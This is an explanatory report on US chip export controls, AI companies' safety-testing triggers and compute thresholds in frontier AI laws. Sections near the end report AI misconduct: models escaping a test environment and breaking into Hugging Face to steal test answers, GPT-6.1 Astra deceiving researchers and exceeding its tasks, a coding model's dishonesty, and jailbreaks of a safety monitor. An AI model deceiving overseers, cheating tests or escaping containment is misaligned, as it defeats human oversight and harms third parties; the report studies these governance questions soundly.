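Entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List covers advanced AI chips, and it relies mainly on arithmetic. The version in the Federal Register (2025) gives this formula for a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Manufacturers usually count each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so an exporter can calculate TPP by multiplying the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length. For example, a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

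If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. The exporter must also use the speed for "dense" calculations. Many advertisements give a "sparse" speed, which is often twice as high because the chip skips some of the zeros.

The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. Without this measure, a company could split a powerful processor into several small chips, each with a TPP under 4,800, and reconnect them after export.

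| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip that is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" is outside both parts of the entry if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. If its TPP is 4,800 or more, the entry covers it, but the exporter may be able to use a licence exception. Using the exception for exports to China requires notifying BIS first, and BIS can still require a licence.

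### The RTX 4090 and its slower twin

The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published specifications. The RTX 4090 and 4090D are gaming graphics cards with chips of about 609 square millimetres. The H20 and H200 are data-centre chips of about 814 square millimetres.

| Product | Dense 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Density | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 661 trillion | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, with an exception possible |
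| RTX 4090D | 588 trillion | 4,707 | 7.7 | Outside 3A090 |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 2.9 | Outside 3A090 |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |

Nvidia's advertised figure for the 4090, 1,321 trillion operations per second, is for sparse calculations, so an exporter who used it would get twice the correct total processing performance (TPP).

In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the 4090D for the Chinese market. It has 14,592 of the 4090's 16,384 processing cores and the same top clock speed, so its TPP is 11% lower, at 98% of the limit. Its density is well above 5.92, so it is outside 3A090.a only because Nvidia did not design or market it for data centres.

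Treating gaming cards more leniently is reasonable because they have a large civilian market, and the 4090 is less suited than a data-centre chip to training big models. It has only 24 gigabytes of memory and no fast direct link to other cards. But a buyer can put eight 4090Ds in a server without changing the card's classification, which depends on what the product was designed and marketed for. Other controls on the buyer or the use may still apply.

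### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia built the H20 for Chinese data centres, so it can't benefit from the lighter treatment of gaming cards. It stays outside the export-control entry because its total processing performance (TPP) is 32 points below the 2,400 limit and its performance density is too low for the limits that start at a TPP of 1,600. The density is low because Nvidia gave the H20 much less computing power than the H200 but kept the chip area the same.

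The H20 does only 15% as much arithmetic as the H200, which makes it much slower for training. But it can read its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than Nvidia's H100, an older data-centre chip with the same TPP as the H200. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which often limits how quickly a finished model can answer users. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government could do this by letter, without changing 3A090.

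BIS had already revised the entry once because chip designers had worked around it. The original rule of October 2022 covered a fast chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A800 kept the A100's computing power but cut the transfer rate to 400. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, manufacturers could also understate the rate or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that buyers adjusted afterwards. BIS dropped the transfer-rate condition in October 2023 and introduced the present limits.

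Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed licence applications to export some more powerful chips to China case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 easily meets both limits. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, but its TPP of about 20,920 is less than half a percent under the limit, which suggests that officials chose the number with existing products in mind.

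The H200 is still in 3A090.a and still needs a licence, and BIS changed only how it judges applications. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are exported, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), and BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to send the same chips to China from a third country.

### When the factory must assume the worst

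A factory that makes chips for other companies may not know how its customers will market them, and a customer could describe a data-centre processor as a chip for cars. The 2025 text of 3A090 therefore requires the factory, and companies that package chips, to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centres.

A statement from the customer isn't enough to overcome this presumption. The factory can rely on a datasheet from a chip designer that BIS has approved or that meets certain conditions. It can also show that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, if the factory itself or an approved company does the packaging. The factory can estimate the transistor count from the chip's area and the manufacturing process, without relying on the customer's word.

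The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status. In November, BIS also narrowed the ways some designers without this status can overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm lists no changes that month to the performance limits in 3A090.

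### The short life of the control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS extended export classification to AI models with its AI Diffusion Rule, which created entry 4E091 for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. BIS explained in the Federal Register that advanced models increasingly let people without special training write code or use scientific tools.

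The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. It exempted open models, whose weights anyone could download, and closed models trained with less computing power than the largest open one. More closed models would therefore have become exempt as developers released larger open models. Using a closed model through a website would not have triggered the control, because the customer would not have received the weights.

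The exemption for open models was practical, since a licence can't control a file that is already public. But it also let a company remove its model from the entry by publishing the weights, which would make them available to every country. Few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid a licence application, so the exemption's larger effect was to leave the most easily copied models uncontrolled.

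Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026.

BIS did not create a new entry for model weights. A company may still need a licence to send weights to a sanctioned buyer or for a prohibited military use, but the amount of computing power used in training no longer triggers a licence requirement. Ending that requirement may have only a modest effect, because companies seldom transfer the weights of their best closed models, and people who steal weights would not apply for a licence. However, a company that wants to store such weights on a server abroad no longer has to explain to BIS how it will protect them.

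The gap between announcing the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and removing it also caused confusion about chips. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. For the most powerful chips, the rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, and some exporters asked whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still enforcing it for those chips. BIS confirmed that it was in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

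### Renting a chip instead of buying one

A Chinese company that could not import an H200 could often rent one in another country. It could, for instance, send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download it. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing power in this way, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export law applied to goods, software and technical information that crossed a border or reached a foreign person, but in a rental the chip stayed where it was and the customer received the results of a calculation.

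This distinction makes less sense for AI training than it did when the main worry was that someone might take a chip apart or install it in a missile. The customer wants the trained model, so the chip's location hardly matters. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the Chinese company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls.

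The AI Diffusion Rule had tried to limit such rentals. According to a summary on JD Supra, it required buyers in certain transactions to promise not to transfer the chips outside a group of 18 destinations, including by renting out access to them. This requirement was never enforced.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security directly restricted rentals of computing power in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence before sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later starts renting to such companies also needs a licence, even if its chips arrived legally. Centres already renting to them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027,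 to get one.

BIS controls rentals of computing power by requiring a licence to ship a chip or to change how a data centre uses it. It has not declared that every rental is an export. The rule therefore seems not to cover a chip that has never left the United States, so a Chinese company might still rent computing power from a data centre in Virginia.

The Remote Access Security Act would address this more directly. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. A new category meant to close one gap could therefore leave another.

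### How much computing power counts as significant

BIS set the threshold for rentals at a combined TPP of 12 million, which a data centre would exceed by renting out 758 H200s. A company running 757 of them at 40% of their top speed for dense 16-bit arithmetic would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. It could therefore use or adapt a large model without triggering the rule, but could not realistically train one that required 10²⁶ operations.

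A combined limit makes it harder to avoid the rule by spreading the work across many chips. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count together if they are linked to share resources and work as a whole. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected centres. Training one large model across them would be slow and awkward, but the company could easily run a separate copy of a finished model at each.

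The rule also makes an exception based on purpose. It requires no licence for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can switch from running a recommender to training a language model, and a data centre's operator may not know which its customer is doing. The operator would have to inspect the customer's work or trust the customer's account of it.

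BIS uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" throughout the rule, following an executive order. The new term does not change any chip's classification, because 3A090 depends on performance.

### Software that reads satellite images

In January 2020, BIS controlled a type of software that helps users find objects in satellite images. A broad control on "AI for image analysis" would have covered farm-mapping programs and perhaps photo albums, so BIS wrote a very specific one. Entry 0D521 covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, then a standard kind of image-recognition model, to analyse geospatial images. The software also had to do all of the following:

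- let users mark examples of an object through a graphical interface
- adjust the examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on examples that showed the object and others that did not
- find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern

A program could meet this description if it let an analyst mark 50 missile launchers, trained a network on them and searched a desert for more. A program that could already recognise missile launchers when it arrived might not, because its user would not train anything. A program that learned from a typed description instead of marked examples would not qualify either. Many newer image models would also fall outside the entry, even if they found launchers more reliably, because they use a different kind of network called a transformer.

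The narrow wording excluded most commercial software, and an exporter could compare its product with the description feature by feature. But the control covered only one way of doing the job. BIS also put the software in a temporary class, whose entries lapse unless BIS renews them or moves them to a permanent place on the list. An exporter therefore has to check whether its product fits the description and whether the entry is still in force.

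### Facial recognition and "covert" surveillance

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 takes the opposite approach and defines "cyber-surveillance items" by their purpose. They must be specially designed to enable covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Some of these products, including certain equipment for intercepting mobile phones, are on the EU's control list and need an export licence regardless of how they will be used. An unlisted product needs a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

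Much facial-recognition software falls outside this definition. A company might develop a product that lets employees into an office by comparing their faces with a list. The employees know about the camera, and the company didn't design the product for covert surveillance. If a foreign police force then connects it to hidden cameras to search for protesters, the use is covert, but the product's design hasn't changed.

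In guidelines issued in 2024, the European Commission accepted that facial recognition does not automatically qualify as a cyber-surveillance item, because it has many other uses. Software that can analyse stored video may qualify, but the exporter must still examine whether it was specially designed for covert surveillance. The word "covert" excludes some of the most intrusive systems. If a government puts up signs telling people that cameras will identify them, the surveillance is open, and the supplier may need no licence under this definition.

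The narrow wording avoids requiring a licence for every product that recognises faces, including phones, door locks and photo software. But the definition was meant to deal with repression, and secrecy is a poor measure of repression. People may stay away from a protest because they know a camera can identify them.

### Numbers and purposes

Purpose tests can cover products that nobody had thought of when the rule was written, but exporters can't always predict the result. With a numerical limit, an exporter and a customs officer can both classify a chip from its datasheet and reach the same answer. Even so, one business commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 chip rule, and that others might break it by mistake or refuse legal sales to be safe (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). BIS disagreed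 but simplified the calculation.

An export limit can still work when companies design products to fit under it. A government can judge the limit by how much useful capability a product has to lose to get under it. Nvidia gave up 85% of the H200's arithmetic performance to keep the H20 outside 3A090, so the rule greatly reduced each chip's training speed. The rule achieved little with the 4090D, which lost only 11% compared with the 4090. Measuring the loss by TPP alone overstates the rule's success with the H20, because the chip kept its fast memory. CSIS adds that the 2022 rule underestimated how far Chinese companies could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips.

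A fixed limit also covers more ordinary products as they improve. The 4090's successor, the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 6,700, and later gaming cards will probably be faster. If BIS keeps the limit at 4,800, more gaming cards will need a licence or an exception. If it raises the limit to avoid this, it will also stop controlling more powerful cards that a buyer can put in a server.

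## Which models do AI companies fully test before release?

Export controls leave safety testing to AI companies, and each company mostly decides how thoroughly to test a model before release.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other developers have each adopted a safety framework. This is a policy that names dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets out what the company will do if a model has them. Companies normally report their tests in a system card (Google calls it a model card) when they release a model. New models come out quickly, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 alone (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The frameworks therefore require full testing only for models that meet certain conditions, or review triggers.

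### What triggers an evaluation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated release with "a plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that the company's existing safeguards don't address. It gives these examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company
- any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use
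- a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it
- a smaller update, or a compressed version of a model, that turns out to be unexpectedly more capable

Elapsed time is not among OpenAI's triggers for testing. A model that does trigger testing goes through automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask human experts to investigate further. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in any area, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development.

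The same panel decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It only makes recommendations about safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions.

When a model is below OpenAI's High threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This is sensible, because a compressed model is usually weaker than the original. There is an exception for unexpected gains in capability, but it works only if somebody runs enough tests to notice them.

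The list of dangers also limits what OpenAI tests. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025 because the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document about the company's legal duties, lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk but suggests that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

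According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google promises in its framework to evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accuses several AI companies of breaking their own policies. Internal safety councils make the decisions at Google.

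Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, calls for a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and for a published discussion of any significantly more capable model released in between. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decisions.

Anthropic and Google both used to have numerical triggers for testing. In 2024 Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. Google aimed to test after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning. Numerical triggers leave less room for argument than wording such as "meaningful new capabilities". But they can miss important changes because, as OpenAI notes in its framework, newer training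 methods can add capabilities without as much extra training.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. The next day, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its safety findings for each frontier model.

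OpenAI can claim that it kept this promise because it decides which of its models are frontier models. The framework lists two of the company's reasoning models, o1 and o3, as examples but gives no test for whether another model qualifies. GPT-4.1 was weaker than o1 and o3 but stronger than GPT-4o, an older model that did have a system card. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that system cards are the industry's main way of telling the public what safety testing a company has done.

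OpenAI gave fuller reasons in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems team, said the model offered no new ways of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than o3. OpenAI also published GPT-4.1's results on a new page, the Safety Evaluations Hub. The results covered harmful requests, attempts to get around the model's restrictions, factual errors and conflicting instructions, but not weapons or cyberattacks.

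Heidecke's argument is fairly strong for those omitted dangers. If o3 can't help a novice make a weapon, a less capable model probably can't either. The argument is less convincing about how a model behaves, because a less capable model can behave worse. Within weeks of the release, the researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often than GPT-4o did.

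### "Experimental" models and coding models

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and called it "experimental". It published the model card on 16 April. Google said that it publishes a card once a model becomes generally available, and that it had already tested this one. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise of openness it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. If Google's account is right, the label delayed only the publication of the tests, but the public was using the model in the meantime and couldn't check whether Google had tested it.

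A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on a problem. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, because the performance increase looked material. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model, which would fit the timing, but Google has not confirmed this.

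xAI exempted a model from one of its safety limits because of the model's intended purpose. The company's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to a model for writing code. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may matter more in a coding model, because such a model can act on a computer without anyone checking each step.

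### How GPT-5.3-Codex got its rating

The most detailed dispute about a company's own trigger concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the warning level on all three of the company's hacking tests.

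GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous version, had missed the rating because its performance was not consistent enough. OpenAI measures consistency with a benchmark in which models have to find and exploit flaws in web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 87% of the time and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. This small difference may have helped decide which model needed the stricter safeguards, although the Safety Advisory Group also considers other evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex also completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

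Those safeguards included monitoring conversations for signs of hacking and asking some users to verify their identity. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitoring system and found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that got past it on every sample request. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still released the model, reasoning that the monitor was only one of several layers of protection. OpenAI must run such tests when a model is rated High, but it also judges whether the results are good enough.

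### The wording in dispute

All of these measures guard against malicious users. The dispute was about misalignment, the risk that the model itself would act against its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging research inside OpenAI.

For models with High cybersecurity capability, the Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use within the company. It sets no other condition on this requirement. The next column lists the risks, and one entry begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which means the ability to carry out something like a complete cyberattack over a long period without human direction.

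The Midas Project argued that the High rating required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had not put them in place. California's SB 53 makes large developers follow their published frameworks, so the group also accused OpenAI of breaking state law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous and that it meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but mostly after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal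 safeguards report on internal risks.

OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework. An entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any area, which makes sense as a rule for models that have both long-range autonomy and one of those ratings. But that entry would then already cover a High cyber model with long-range autonomy, so the separate line under cybersecurity would add little unless it also applied to models without that autonomy.

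At least one outside reader had understood the framework that way from the start. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggers such safeguards. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also said the documents did not look ambiguous. The critics' reading is better, although reading a list of safeguards together with the risks beside it is not absurd.

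Even on OpenAI's reading, the exemption depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied instead on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. Outside evidence was mixed. US government testers found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours, but the security company Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks.

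OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule the capability out. Its tests for autonomy were weaker, but it didn't apply the same caution there. If it had, its own interpretation of the framework would have required the safeguards.

### What happened afterwards

California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating, and no official finding appears to have become public since. OpenAI promised in the system card to make its meaning explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework, but as of early December 2026, the April 2025 version appears to be the latest.

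OpenAI has changed the document it uses to comply with California's SB 53, and now names the Frontier Governance Framework. This document's middle tier for cyber risk repeats much of the definition of High, but without the line about misalignment safeguards. Instead, OpenAI commits to "appropriate" measures. The company still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but a legal dispute would probably concern the vaguer Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic had already written a separate document for California, which Gallagher calls "significantly thinner" than its main policy.

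The argument about autonomy returned in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). The break-in shows that a model can cause serious harm outside the company that built it before anyone decides to release it. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, because one of the models involved was newly released and the other was more capable still.

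Several experts also thought the break-in met the definition of Critical. One way for a model to qualify is to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI kept its rating of GPT-5.6 Sol at High.

### Ratings that slowed a company down

A few weeks later, OpenAI applied the Critical category to another model, Astra, before it was sure that Astra belonged there. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model, which it had not yet released. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

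OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI attributed these steps to the Hugging Face break-in as well as to the Critical category.

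OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, and the company released GPT-6 Astra that month. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model only until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard for ending the restriction and decided when Astra had met it.

The break-in and the Astra results also led OpenAI to review more of its work before release. Its earlier monitoring had missed some training runs in which models used tools. The new monitoring covers all such runs for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. OpenAI was still working on the rules for this.

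The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

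The name "6.1" suggests a modest update to a model that OpenAI had tested and released only weeks earlier. If OpenAI had relied on the earlier model's test results, as Google at first did with Deep Think, it might have missed these problems. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic also applied a category early. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, it said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold can apply to acceleration that the company observes or expects. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

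Anthropic probably had less to lose from this declaration than it would have a year earlier. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted by Gallagher. The company had promised to pause development if it couldn't meet the required safeguards, and a pause would have let competitors get ahead. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in to the pressure. Version 3.0 removed the promise to pause, and so removed much of the reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though its policy still called for a halt, so the prospect of a halt doesn't always deter a company from using a category. However, OpenAI could end that halt itself.

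## Which models and uses do frontier AI laws leave out?

Four laws now set some of the review triggers that AI companies used to choose alone. The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. California's SB 53 followed in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All four rely mainly on how much computing power was used to train a model, so a company can't avoid them just by calling a model "experimental" or "not frontier".

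The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The American laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each model they release, and tell the state about critical incidents. Illinois closely follows the other two states' definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the table treats the three together.

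| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes systemic risk | Above 10²⁶ operations, the model is a "frontier model" |
| Exceptions to the number | The European Commission can add a smaller model or release a larger one | None |
| Company size | No revenue test for systemic risk | The main duties need yearly revenue above $500 million |
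| Later versions | Part of the same model, which the provider must keep assessing | A new report if the model is "substantially modified" |
| What counts as release | Supplying the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business | Making the model available to a third party |

### Working out the compute

Developers can estimate training compute from a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its training tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. This gives a rule of thumb:

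training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Here are three invented models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Which thresholds it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Neither |
| B | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | The EU's |
| C | 1 trillion | 40 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | Both |

Model A's provider still has some duties in Europe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model must normally document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.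 According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²². It raised the threshold because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research non-profits.

Model B's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵, which may be before training starts. None of the three state laws covers Model B, however rich its developer is. All four laws cover Model C if its developer earns enough.

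The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. Many large models divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 30 trillion tokens, just under the EU threshold.

A model can also cross a threshold after its first training run. The state laws count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) toward the total. Another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations of such training would bring model B to the American threshold.

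### Correcting a bad number

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considers it the most suitable measure for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider has to supply evidence, such as test results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't base its case on safeguards, since checking them is part of the category's purpose. But the standard rises as the best models improve, so a model can leave the category without becoming less dangerous. Model B, for example, might have qualified easily in 2024 and have a good case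 for removal in 2026.

The states have no such procedure. *California SB 53* (2025) requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify that. The legislature decides whether to make any change. It acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

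### Distillation, thinking time and tools

Suppose the developer of model C trains model A on model C's answers. This technique, called distillation, can give a small model much of a large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Model A's own training still takes only 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the state laws don't cover it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The governor signed that version in December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which became law in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no rule on distillation.

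The EU's approach works better for a company's own distilled models. The Commission treats whatever a provider develops from a large training run as part of the same model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make the boundaries hard to draw. A smaller version of model C might therefore keep model C's category. But if a rival distilled model C from its public answers, the new model would have a different provider and probably count as a separate model with a low compute figure.

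Training compute also doesn't change when a developer lets a finished model reason for an hour instead of a minute, or runs a thousand copies and keeps the best answer. Tools can extend what a model can do without further training. A model that only writes text can explain how to attack a network, but with a command line and a memory for its earlier attempts, the same model can try the attack. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes an Anthropic system card in which the company considered it plausible that models with very effective supporting software were not far from one of its thresholds for automating AI research.

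Compute thresholds are still useful despite these gaps, because the largest training runs still produce many of the strongest models, and distilled models are often made from those. AKcompute threshold works reasonably well for identifying which companies to watch, but much less well for deciding that a particular model is safe enough to ignore.

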